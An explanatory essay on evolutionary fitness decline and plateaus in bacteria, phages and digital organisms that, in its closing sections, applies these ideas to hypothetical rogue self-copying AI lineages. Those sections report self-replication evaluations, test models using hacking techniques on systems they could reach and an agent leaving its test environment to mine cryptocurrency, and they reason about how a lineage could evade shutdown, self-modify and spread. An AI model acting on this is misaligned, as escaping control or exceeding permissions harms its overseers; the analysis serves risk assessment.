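| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 7 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 6,700 | 135 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 45 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

Doubling the mutation rate cuts the mutation-free group in the larger population from 6,700 to 45. The population would have to number about 150 million to bring that group back to 6,700. *Failure of the fittest* (2026) finds a similar relationship in a model where a changing environment, rather than harmful mutation, lowers fitness. In both cases, the size an asexual population needs rises exponentially with the strength of the force lowering its fitness. Sexual populations in the model were far less sensitive to population size.

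The table's last row shows that mutations with small costs accumulate most easily, although each one also does less damage.

### Passing a lineage through single individuals

Researchers can make harmful mutations accumulate by repeatedly reducing a population to one individual, chosen without regard to its fitness. They call this a mutation accumulation experiment. Between bottlenecks the population may become very large, but selection remains weak. A bacterial colony that grows from one cell for 25 generations reaches about 33 million cells. The population size that matters for selection is the harmonic mean over those generations, which gives the smallest sizes the most weight:

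25 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) ≈ 12

In *Evolution of mutation rates in hypermutable populations of Escherichia coli*, Singh, Hyun and Sniegowski (2017) calculated from this figure that mutations that reduce fitness by much less than about 8% could accumulate freely in such an experiment.

In 1990, Lin Chao tested the ratchet with phage φ6, whose genome is RNA. A single φ6 particle on a layer of bacteria produces a plaque, a clear spot full of its descendants. Chao started 20 lineages and, within each, grew every new generation of plaques from one plaque picked at random. After 40 such transfers, average fitness had fallen by 22%. Reversals and other helpful mutations were too rare to stop the decline.

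Burch and colleagues later sequenced φ6 lineages from a similar experiment. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) reports that some lineages had more mutations than detectable drops in fitness, so some mutations were probably neutral. Mutations with small effects were more common than those with large ones.

RNA viruses make unusually many copying errors. φ6's error rate per letter is at least 30,000 times the LTEE ancestor's, so the experiment left open whether the ratchet mattered in organisms that copy their genomes more accurately. In 1996, Dan Andersson and Diarmaid Hughes reported testing this in 444 lineages of the bacterium *Salmonella*, which they also passed repeatedly through single cells. After 1,700 generations, about 1% of the lineages grew noticeably more slowly. Some lineages had also lost the ability to make particular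 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Such losses accumulate easily because making amino acids requires so many genes. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* reports 59 that are each essential for it in the related *E. coli*.

Andersson and Hughes could detect only obvious losses of fitness. The same year, Travis Kibota and Michael Lynch looked for smaller losses in 50 lineages of *E. coli* passed through single-cell bottlenecks for about 7,500 generations. If harmful mutations arise independently in each lineage at a rate of *U* per generation, and each lowers fitness by *s*, then average fitness falls by *Us* per generation and the variance in fitness among lineages rises by *Us*². Kibota and Lynch therefore estimated *U* by dividing the square of the per-generation fall in average fitness by the per-generation rise in variance.

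Suppose that lineages gain an average of one harmful mutation each, and that each mutation lowers fitness by 2%. Average fitness falls by 0.02 and the variance among lineages rises by 0.0004, so the method correctly estimates 0.02² / 0.0004 = 1 mutation per lineage. But if half of the mutations lower fitness by 1% and half by 3%, average fitness falls by the same amount while the variance rises by 0.0005, and the estimate drops to 0.8. Unequal effects make the method underestimate the number of mutations and overestimate their average harm.

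Kibota and Lynch estimated that *E. coli* acquires at least 0.0002 harmful mutations per cell per generation, each reducing fitness by at most about 1.2% on average. These estimates imply a total fitness loss of under 2% over the experiment. The LTEE populations gained about 42% in the same number of generations, according to the power law. In bacteria with ordinary mutation rates, fitness therefore falls much more slowly under the harshest bottlenecks than it rises during early adaptation in a large population.

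Even single-cell bottlenecks do not remove selection completely, because faster-growing cells leave more descendants in a colony and are therefore more likely to found the next one. *Selection bias in colony-based microbial mutation accumulation lines*, a 2026 preprint, combined 10,856 mutations from experiments with normal microbes. Mutations that alter proteins appeared 7.7% less often than those that do not, which suggests that selection had removed some of the harmful ones. The figure is provisional because most of the original studies did not account for the fact that some kinds of mutation occur more often than others.

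In one case, selection made lineages of the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* fitter on average, despite daily single-colony bottlenecks that were expected to reduce fitness. *Frequent Beneficial Mutations during Single-Colony Serial Transfer of Streptococcus pneumoniae* attributes this to better survival in colonies that had stopped growing. At least one mutation that helped on plates came with a large drop in growth rate in broth, so measuring only growth in broth would have shown a decline.

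### From falling fitness to extinction

In these experiments, the researchers set the size of each bottleneck. If the number of survivors depends on fitness instead, decline can accelerate. Less fit organisms leave a smaller population, where chance has a larger effect, so harmful mutations accumulate faster and lower fitness further. Biologists call this mutational meltdown. Drugs that raise a virus's mutation rate might drive it extinct in this way. Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, modelled how long that would take.

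In 2001, Clifford Zeyl and colleagues tried to produce a mutational meltdown in yeast. They founded 12 populations from a normal strain and 12 from a strain with a mutation rate about 100 times higher. Each day they diluted every population by a fixed factor, which kept the effective population size near 250. Because the factor was fixed, a population that grew more slowly would start the next day with fewer cells.

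Two of the twelve populations with the high mutation rate died out during 175 transfers, or about 2,900 generations. One died out immediately after a large drop in fitness. When Zeyl and colleagues restarted it from frozen samples, copies from after the drop consistently died out again, while copies from before it did not, so the cause was inherited damage and not a laboratory accident. None of the normal populations died out, and they became fitter on average, so a population of 250 was evidently large enough for yeast with an ordinary mutation rate to keep adapting.

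Singh and colleagues used an *E. coli* strain whose mutation rate was up to 4,500 times normal. They passed 40 populations through a single-cell bottleneck every day for 50 days, or about 1,250 generations. Fitness declined, and 11 populations died out, two of the 20 on a rich medium and nine of the 20 on a poor one.

The survivors tended to evolve lower mutation rates. By one measure, the rate fell significantly in 12 of the 18 surviving populations on the rich medium, and in seven of the nine measurable survivors on the poor one. The populations that died out tended to have evolved rates even higher than their ancestor's. Singh and colleagues suggest that once a cell can barely grow, a mutation that prevents further damage is beneficial enough to spread despite the bottlenecks. They did not establish why the rate rose in the other populations. Mutations that damage DNA repair may have accumulated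 by chance.

### What stops or reverses the decline

A larger population can reverse the damage. In 1999, Christina Burch and Chao took a φ6 clone that had lost fitness in an earlier mutation accumulation experiment and let it evolve with bottlenecks of 10 to 10,000 phages. Singhal and colleagues describe how fitness rose quickly in the populations with wide bottlenecks, through mutations with large benefits, while populations with narrow bottlenecks gained mutations with small benefits one after another. Mutations with large benefits are rare, so a small population is unlikely to produce one.

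Small populations may therefore decline partly because they produce too few beneficial mutations to offset the harmful ones. In *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026) compared the two causes using a model of sexually reproducing organisms with 100 harmful mutations for every beneficial one. Populations below about 3,700 individuals lost fitness. Near that threshold, a smaller population gained less fitness from beneficial mutations and lost more to harmful ones, and the first effect was 85% as large as the second. When a worsening environment also lowered fitness by 10% about every 6,000 generations, the threshold rose to about 4,700 and the shortage of beneficial mutations became the more important cause.

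Exchanging genes can also undo clicks of the ratchet. The φ6 genome consists of three separate segments, and when two phages infect the same cell, their offspring can inherit segments from both. If one parent has a harmful mutation in its large segment and the other has one in its small segment, some offspring will carry neither mutation. Others will carry both, and selection removes these more easily than it removes either parent. According to Singhal and colleagues, early experiments found that this mixing reversed the ratchet.

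Bacteria can take up DNA from dead cells. In the simulations in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, this DNA carried more harmful mutations on average than the DNA of living cells, so a typical transfer harmed the recipient. Frequent transfer still stopped the ratchet because it occasionally recreated the least-mutated type. Larger populations needed less transfer to stop the ratchet.

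Gene exchange may not prevent fitness from declining if very weakly harmful mutations are common enough. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* modelled gut bacteria under that assumption, and fitness declined even in a population of a billion with frequent recombination. But the model matched data from real gut bacteria poorly, so this decline may not occur in them.

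### Population size and the level at which fitness settles

Even without gene exchange, a small population's fitness does not have to fall forever. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, tested this with φX174, the phage that Wichman and colleagues used. They started some populations from a fit ancestor and others from unfit ones, and transferred 3, 10, 30 or 100 plaques each time. A chemical treatment before every transfer kept the mutation rate high. If fitness settles at a level that depends on population size, populations of the same size should approach the same level, from above if their founder was fit and from below if it was unfit.

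After 90 transfers, or about 450 generations, the results largely matched this prediction. At bottlenecks of 3 and 10, all six populations with fit founders had lost fitness. Of the four with unfit founders, one had improved, two had barely changed and one had declined slightly. At bottlenecks of 30 and 100, five of six populations with fit founders had gained fitness. Silander and colleagues sequenced one phage from each population and found that populations with similar fitness had mostly different mutations, which ruled out contamination as the reason their fitness had converged.

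To find out why the decline stopped, they measured the effects of new mutations in three fit and three unfit populations, whose fitness differed about 300-fold. For each population, they compared 50 parents with 50 offspring. The average size of a mutation's effect, helpful or harmful, did not differ significantly between the groups. But the estimated share of helpful mutations was zero in the fit populations and about 16% in the unfit ones. The evidence was clear in only two of the three unfit populations.

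A simplified version of their model shows how this could halt the decline. Suppose every mutation changes fitness by 0.35 per transfer, the average they measured, in one direction or the other. The probability that a helpful mutation takes over, divided by the probability for a harmful one, is

e^(2(*N* − 1)*s*)

With *N* = 3, this is e^1.4, or about 4, so gains and losses balance when harmful mutations are four times as common as helpful ones, or when about 20% of mutations are helpful. With *N* = 10, a helpful mutation is more than 500 times as likely to take over as a harmful one, so balance requires only about 0.2% to be helpful and fitness settles at a higher level. Silander and colleagues allowed mutations to differ in size and calculated that 18% would be helpful at balance in the smallest populations, close to the 16% they had measured.

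Few of the helpful mutations could have been exact reversals, because the chemical mostly changed the DNA letter C to T and almost never T to C. Most of the helpful mutations were probably compensatory, meaning they offset damage elsewhere in the genome. Their share also grew faster than it would have if each harmful mutation had made the same number of repairs possible. Very unfit phages therefore seem to have several ways to compensate for each defect.

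The level at which fitness plateaus can depend on the founder as well as on population size. Singhal and colleagues describe a φ6 experiment in which populations from two different founders reached different maximum fitness levels.

The evidence for a plateau in large populations is also weaker than the evidence that small ones stop declining. Silander and colleagues continued three copies of their fittest population with a bottleneck of 250. None changed significantly in fitness over 275 generations, and the researchers concluded that the population was at or near its fitness limit. But in the LTEE, even 10,000 generations were sometimes too few to detect a gain that was clear over 20,000.

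### Why the LTEE populations do not decline

The LTEE populations also pass through a bottleneck every day, but 5 million cells survive it. With Kibota and Lynch's estimates of *U* = 0.0002 and *s* = 0.012, about 98% of those cells, or 4.9 million, should carry no harmful mutation, which is too many for chance to plausibly eliminate. Even if a hypermutator produces 100 times as many harmful mutations, about 940,000 cells should still carry none.

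Mutations with much smaller effects could still accumulate. If every harmful mutation reduced fitness by only one part in 100,000, the formula would give 0.01 mutation-free cells in a normal population, and the ratchet would turn. But mutations can't accumulate faster than they arise, so at 0.0002 per generation, a lineage would collect at most about ten in 50,000 generations and lose about 0.01% of its fitness.

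A severe dilution can speed up adaptation if enough cells survive. In *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*, Izutsu, Lake and colleagues (2024) grew 48 populations of the LTEE's ancestral bacteria for 150 days. Each day they diluted 12 of the populations twofold, 12 eightfold, 12 a hundredfold and 12 a thousandfold. Even the thousandfold dilution left more than 100,000 cells. Fitness rose more with the hundredfold and thousandfold dilutions than with the eightfold one.

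Harsher dilution eliminates more new mutants, but the survivors go through more generations before the next transfer. A thousandfold dilution allows about ten generations a day, compared with three for an eightfold dilution. An earlier theory had put the best dilution at about eightfold, and simulations by Izutsu and colleagues confirmed this when beneficial mutations were extremely rare. At the rate estimated from the LTEE, however, a flask produces about 850 beneficial mutations a day. Clonal interference would eliminate nearly all of them anyway, so losing most of them to dilution matters little, and the extra generations let the best ones spread sooner.

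## Digital organisms under random mutation

A digital organism is a short program that copies itself inside a simulated computer, which introduces random errors into the copies. The programs compete for memory and processor time, and those that get more processor time reproduce sooner, so the population can evolve. Researchers can record every birth and mutation, undo a single change, and repeat a run under different rules.

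### Tierra

Thomas Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, an early system of digital organisms. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks a program. Ray therefore designed a language that tolerates such changes better. It has only 32 instructions, and a program locates parts of its own code by searching for matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. The programs run only on a simulated computer, so they are just data to the real one.

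A Tierra run starts with one program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. The program finds its beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. A copy takes just over 800 steps. Tierra makes a random change about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3% and 8% of the first program's offspring contain a copying error. When memory is 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that have made the most errors. Ray set no goal for the programs, so fitness is success in leaving copies, and it depends on which other programs are nearby.

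Parasites soon appeared. One mutation made a program miscalculate its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the code for copying. They reproduced anyway by running the copying code of their neighbours. Resistant programs then evolved, followed by parasites that overcame the resistance and programs that captured a parasite's processor to copy themselves. All this took about a billion executed instructions. Evolution also made the programs more efficient, by a factor of 5.75 in some experiments. In a run of 15 billion instructions, a program evolved to do several rounds of work in each pass through a loop, a technique that human programmers use.

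### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

Avida is the most widely used software for digital evolution, according to *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*. It differs from Tierra in that researchers can reward programs with extra processor time for performing calculations. In the experiment that Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) describe in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, a program's fitness was

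(genome length / instructions executed per copy) × (product of its rewards)

The first factor measures how efficiently the program copies itself. Programs earned rewards for performing nine logic functions, each of which turns one or two 32-bit strings into a new string. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever its two inputs match and a 0 elsewhere. The programs had to build every function from their only logic instruction, nand. A function that needs at least *n* nand operations earned a reward of 2^*n*, from 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for EQU.

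Each population had 3,600 programs, and its founder could copy itself but perform none of the functions. Over about 16,000 generations, measured at the founder's rate of reproduction, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though more genotypes arose in them on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). In another 360 populations, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, and 124 still evolved EQU. Evolving EQU therefore required rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

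The simpler functions mattered because EQU reused their parts. In one closely studied population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of these instructions eliminated EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions.

The path to EQU in that population had 111 steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The last step before EQU removed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs had that genotype, but one of them produced the mutation that created EQU. Although that mutation also removed another function worth a factor of 4, it raised the product of the rewards eightfold. When the researchers reversed the harmful step, EQU disappeared, which showed that EQU depended on it. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the first program to perform it depended on a harmful mutation immediately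 before.

The experiment shows how random mutation can produce a complex ability, but it is weak evidence about whether fitness gains normally shrink. The researchers chose rewards that grow with difficulty, so a function that usually evolves late can multiply fitness by 32. In the LTEE, late mutations each raise fitness by a few per cent at most.

### Ceilings projected from short runs

In 2018, Wiser and colleagues reported that ceilings projected from the early evolution of digital organisms underestimate later gains. Forecasts from a hyperbola fitted to early LTEE data had also been too low.

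The earlier example shows how this can happen. In each period, the population gains 10 points divided by the period number. A hyperbola drawn through its totals after the first and fourth periods also passes within about 0.3 points of the totals after the second and third. The hyperbola levels off at 32.6 points, but the population passes that level in the fifteenth period and reaches 51.9 points after a hundred.

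A long pause can be misleading too. In Tierra runs that favoured neither long nor short programs, Ray found that programs with 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. At the first program's rate of reproduction, that is very roughly 600 to 4,700 generations. Then programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over within 1 or 2 million executed instructions. Anyone who stopped the slowest run after a billion executed instructions would have seen no sign of the change.

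But digital systems can also have real ceilings. In the 2003 Avida experiment, the nine rewards multiply to 2²⁵, or about 34 million, and a program can earn each reward only once. Once it performs all nine functions, it can improve only by copying itself more efficiently. The founder executed 189 instructions to copy its 50-instruction genome. Since copying an instruction takes at least one step, efficiency could rise less than fourfold. The population with the 111-step path to EQU eventually performed all nine functions.

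### Digital parasites

Other evolving programs can keep changing which abilities help a digital organism. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, added parasites to Avida. Hosts had to perform at least one of the nine functions to get the resources to reproduce, but harder functions brought no more resources than easy ones. A parasite could infect any host that shared one of its functions, and then took 80% of the host's processor time. Hosts and parasites could at first perform only NOT, one of the two easiest functions.

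After about 7,900 generations at the founding host's pace, EQU had evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. Average complexity, measured as the number of nand operations required for a host's hardest function, also rose much faster and further with parasites.

Hosts could not escape parasites just by switching back and forth between two easy functions, because many parasites evolved to perform four or five functions and could still infect hosts that returned to an old one. Hosts did better with functions that few parasites shared, and these were usually harder. When the researchers picked a single resistant host and a single matching parasite in each round, this diversity of parasites disappeared, and hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.

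Hosts became most complex when the parasites could evolve in response to them. In one set of runs, Zaman and colleagues fixed the mix of parasites as it had been halfway through an earlier run. In another, they replayed the parasite changes recorded in an earlier run, regardless of what the hosts did. Both treatments produced more complex hosts than evolution without parasites, but much less complex ones than coevolution. Coevolved hosts also became better at escaping parasites. Mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in them as in hosts that had evolved alone.

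Even so, complexity levelled off. In runs that began with hosts and parasites capable only of EQU, complexity fell at first and then settled at about the level that populations starting from NOT had risen to. Coevolution therefore raised the plateau without removing it. The set of functions also limited what the experiment could show, since none required more than five nand operations.

### Why artificial life runs out of novelty

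Tim Taylor writes in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) that most artificial-life systems soon stop producing anything fundamentally new. Researchers call it open-ended evolution when new and sometimes more complex organisms keep appearing.

Programs can grow longer without becoming more complex. Russell Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured complexity in a Tierra run of 6 billion instructions by estimating how much of each program's code affected its behaviour. If 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything without affecting its behaviour, its complexity is 60. Program length rose from 80 to 526 instructions during the run, but complexity did not increase. The original program scored about 70, while a 397-instruction program that appeared 3.3 billion instructions into the run scored about 34. Standish noted that the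 run was not especially long, and that the scores depend on how one decides whether two programs behave alike.

Simple environments are one likely reason for the stagnation. Standish reports a common view that programs in Tierra and Avida quickly adapt to their surroundings and exhaust the possibilities. Adding tasks to Avida produced more complex programs, which supports this explanation. However, a fixed list of tasks only delays the stagnation.

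Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, argues that evolution will stop if organisms do not interact and the conditions for success never change. The organisms climb to a local optimum, where no available mutation improves fitness. Better ways of generating variation might free them, but they would still stop at the highest possible fitness. To keep adapting, they need conditions that keep changing, which can happen when organisms alter their environment or compete with others that are also evolving. We cannot tell from this argument how soon evolution would stop. Taylor notes that even a fixed set of possibilities may be too large for evolution to explore within the lifetime of the universe. If so, bacteria in an unchanging flask could keep improving for a very long time.

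Digital organisms also have few ways to encode new kinds of function. In Tierra, the software that turns instructions into behaviour is fixed, so programs can't evolve a new way of reading their own code. The parts of digital organisms also usually do only one thing, whereas a biological structure has many physical and chemical properties, so one that evolved for one use may also suit another. Taylor suggests that digital systems could gain new possibilities by drawing on outside resources, for example if trading programs found new sources of data on the internet.

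New niches are scarce as well. Tierra and Avida prevent programs from overwriting one another, which made prolonged evolution possible but also limits how the programs can interact. Taylor thinks this lack of ecological interaction partly explains the stagnation. The parasite experiment partly supports him, since interaction produced much more complexity, though not without limit.

### Recent work with random variation

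Researchers still do not fully agree on what counts as open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that some measures make sense only in Avida, so it is hard to compare systems.

Some recent experiments start without a self-copying program. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with random 32-byte programs that mutated and interacted in pairs. Programs that correctly evaluated a polynomial got more chances to interact, and self-copying evolved together with the ability to evaluate the polynomial. In a related system, *BFF* (2026) found that random mutation alone produces self-copying programs at least as easily as interaction does, but that they need interaction to spread. These results concern how copying and useful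 functions begin, and do not show whether improvement later slows.

*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) addresses continued growth more directly. In its models, patterns compete on scores from a hash function, a formula that turns any input into an apparently arbitrary number. Because the formula accepts patterns of any size, there are always new patterns to score. With 1,000 types of cell, there are a million ways to fill a two-cell pattern and a billion ways to fill a three-cell one.

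One version, on a grid, showed no meaningful adaptation or growth despite an endless supply of possible patterns, apparently because patterns had no lasting identity as individuals. A later version that treated each group of connected cells as an individual produced continued adaptation and growing patterns. Patterns grew larger when they competed only with others fairly close by. They became more varied when the outcome of some contests depended on the particular pair of competitors. But when the outcome of every contest did, patterns stayed small and simple, because no pattern was consistently better than the rest.

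Horiguchi and Sayama describe the growth in their successful version as unbounded, but the runs that compared these conditions lasted only 2,000 steps. Growth in size may also have little to do with better adaptation. The model picks competitors by choosing occupied cells at random, so a pattern with 100 cells enters contests ten times as often as one with 10. On larger grids, this advantage helped set off runaway growth in which size came to dominate.

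## Evidence on self-copying AI and how far the comparison holds

Unlike digital organisms, which evolve on computers that researchers provide, a rogue AI agent would have to obtain its own computing power, copy itself there and keep the copies running while people tried to shut them down. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of an AI lineage that has done this. That is only weak evidence that none has existed, since a lineage that hid well or died out within days might go unreported. Tests of whether AI models could start such a lineage are more informative.

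### Tests of self-copying

In 2024, the AI evaluation organisation METR considered whether rogue agents could acquire resources, evade shutdown and multiply until they matched the output of millions of people. It found no decisive barriers, according to Longterm Wiki.

Models have since become much better at the steps self-copying requires. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, the institute's tests of these skills. On a set of 11 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep their access.

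An agent can score well on each step and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence. If it had a 60% chance of success at each of four stages, and failures at different stages were unrelated, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

Later tests covered the whole self-copying sequence. In a study Palisade Research published in May 2026, the success rate of Anthropic's leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, and OpenAI's rose from 0% to 33%, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

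*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines whether models could spread across cheap consumer devices. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the full sequence of steps in simplified tests. These tests left out some security steps, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think a lineage on such devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point, but that it might take days to double.

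A model that can copy itself may not try to. In a report covering models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. In 2026, set-up errors in tests gave three of Anthropic's models internet access, although their instructions described an offline simulation. According to InfoQ (2026), the models used basic hacking techniques on systems they took to be part of the test, but did not try to copy themselves out. Live Science reports that an experimental agent, described in December 2025 by researchers linked to Alibaba, left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining could in principle help an agent pay for computing power.

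These tests show whether a model can make a working copy of itself. Unlike the LTEE, they don't show whether copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit, which versions leave more descendants, or how fitness changes over many generations. No one has measured a fitness trajectory for self-copying AI, so any forecast of a plateau has to rely on comparisons with other evolving systems.

### Whether AI systems would evolve like wild organisms

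In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection, which will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich instead compare AI development to domestication, because developers choose which systems to keep and can choose obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

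Biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", whose abstract appears on The Living Library. In breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios selection arises without human control. A rogue AI lineage would be in an ecosystem scenario. Both groups consider such a scenario dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is.

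Researchers disagree about whether domestication makes AI systems easier to control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour, which had no effect on human control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But skill at chess does not help a program obtain computing power or copy files, whereas the general skills that developers now select for have also raised scores on tests of self-copying.

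Models with downloadable weights are another point of dispute because anyone can copy and modify them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and animals without any central plan. He argues that selection is not blind as long as people choose which versions to keep, even if some of them have bad intentions.

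In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry state that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting. This is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute's finding, although "without prompting" can mean either that nobody asked for a copy or that nobody helped once the task had begun. Either way, the replication happened in tests, not in lineages living on their own. Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so breeders may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

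Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios but think regulators can't use it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether an AI system and the software around it can evolve, as well as how capable the model is.

If Boudry is right that today's models are thoroughly domesticated, a newly rogue lineage would be poorly adapted to surviving on its own. The LTEE's ancestor was also new to its flasks, and its descendants made their largest gains in the first 2,000 generations. A rogue lineage might therefore improve quickly at first, and its early progress would be weak evidence of where it would end up.

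### What is copied and how accurately

While a bacterium passes on its DNA, an AI agent would have to pass on its weights, or at least access to them, along with its scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and program code around the model). At two bytes per weight, a model with 9 billion weights takes up 18 gigabytes, about 15,000 times the information in the *E. coli* genome.

If an agent copied those weights with the same error rate per weight as the LTEE ancestor had per DNA letter, each copy would have an average of 0.8 altered weights. Computers can copy files much more accurately. A checksum is a short number calculated from a whole file, and comparing the checksums of the original and the copy reveals almost any accidental change. An agent could then discard the faulty copy and make another.

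Verified copying would stop random errors from accumulating through Muller's ratchet, but random mutations were also the source of every improvement in the LTEE. A lineage of exact copies that never changed in any other way would be on a plateau from the start, and a countermeasure that worked against one copy would probably work against all of them.

A checksum can confirm that a copy matches its parent, but it can't show whether the changes the parent made to itself were harmful. Suppose one in ten new copies contains a harmful change that its parent made by mistake, and each such change lowers fitness by 2%. As in the earlier ratchet example, which used the same numbers, only about seven agents in a lineage of 1,000 would be free of harmful changes, and chance could easily eliminate them.

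Unlike bacteria, agents could keep old versions of themselves and go back to them, but an agent would first have to notice that the old version was better. If a change lowered its success rate at some task from 50% to 48%, the agent would need nearly 10,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Agents could therefore undo large mistakes fairly easily, but small ones might build up and make the lineage's fitness plateau at a lower level.

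### Where changes come from

Random changes would be a poor source of improvement for a rogue AI lineage. If 10,000 agents each made a copy every four days, the lineage would make 2,500 copies a day, compared with 495 million cell divisions in an LTEE flask. Its generations would also be slower. The LTEE's first 2,000 generations took about ten months, but 2,000 generations of the AI lineage would take 22 years at four days each.

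This gives some support to Boudry's view that dangerous drives would take a long time to evolve. He argues that a desire for dominance must come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But the calculation assumes that agents change only by accident and only when they copy themselves. An agent that could edit its own scaffold might make many changes between copies, so the number of generations would no longer limit how fast it changes.

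Directed variation, in which an agent proposes changes because it expects them to help, could also reach improvements that random mutation rarely finds. Lenski and Travisano suggested that further large gains in the LTEE might need several mutations at once. An agent could make all the changes together and test only the result. This makes a plateau less likely when better versions exist but each individual change towards them is harmful. It does not help if no better version exists, or if the agent can't work out what to change.

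### Whether improvements are inherited and shared

Bacteria can respond to their surroundings by switching genes on and off, but lasting improvement in the LTEE depended on mutations. An AI agent that learned something useful could save it to memory and pass that record to its copies. Passing on acquired traits in this way is called Lamarckian inheritance. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the paper on evolvable AI, lists it among the ways AI evolution could be faster than biological evolution.

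Inherited learning makes an early plateau less likely, because each copy can start where its parent stopped. But copies would also inherit mistaken beliefs. A note that a certain method never works could stop all of an agent's descendants from trying it again, even after conditions changed. Early insertions of mobile DNA may have similarly prevented later improvements in some LTEE populations, though an agent could delete a note more easily than a cell can recover a lost gene.

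Agents can also pass know-how to agents that are not their descendants, which the LTEE's asexual bacteria cannot do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The agents shared intermediate findings and built on promising ones. They proposed a solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean, a proof-checking language. An agent might also take useful code from outside its lineage. A Stuff article on the evolvable AI paper compares this to horizontal gene transfer, in which bacteria acquire genes from other bacteria.

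Sharing would reduce clonal interference. Two agents with improvements of 5% and 8% could combine them and gain 13.4% if the changes worked well together, whereas asexual bacteria would usually lose the smaller one. Sharing could also undo clicks of the ratchet by replacing a damaged part of one agent with an intact part from another.

However, Baake and colleagues showed that clonal interference slows adaptation in their model of the LTEE without changing the shape of the fitness curve. If the same holds for AI agents, sharing would let a lineage reach each level of fitness sooner, but its gains would still shrink. It is also unclear whether rival lineages would share. OpenAI's agents were working on a common problem, while rogue lineages might compete for the same computers. They would then have reason to hide what they knew or plant harmful code, and some might live off others as Tierra's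 parasites did.

### Defenders and a changing environment

LTEE researchers keep conditions the same for decades. A rogue AI lineage would face changing hardware, software and prices, as well as new AI systems from companies that keep improving them. It could adapt to some of these changes without evolving. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In the LTEE, the bacteria took about 31,000 generations to start using the citrate in their flasks, but an agent may be able to work out how to use a new resource within its own lifetime.

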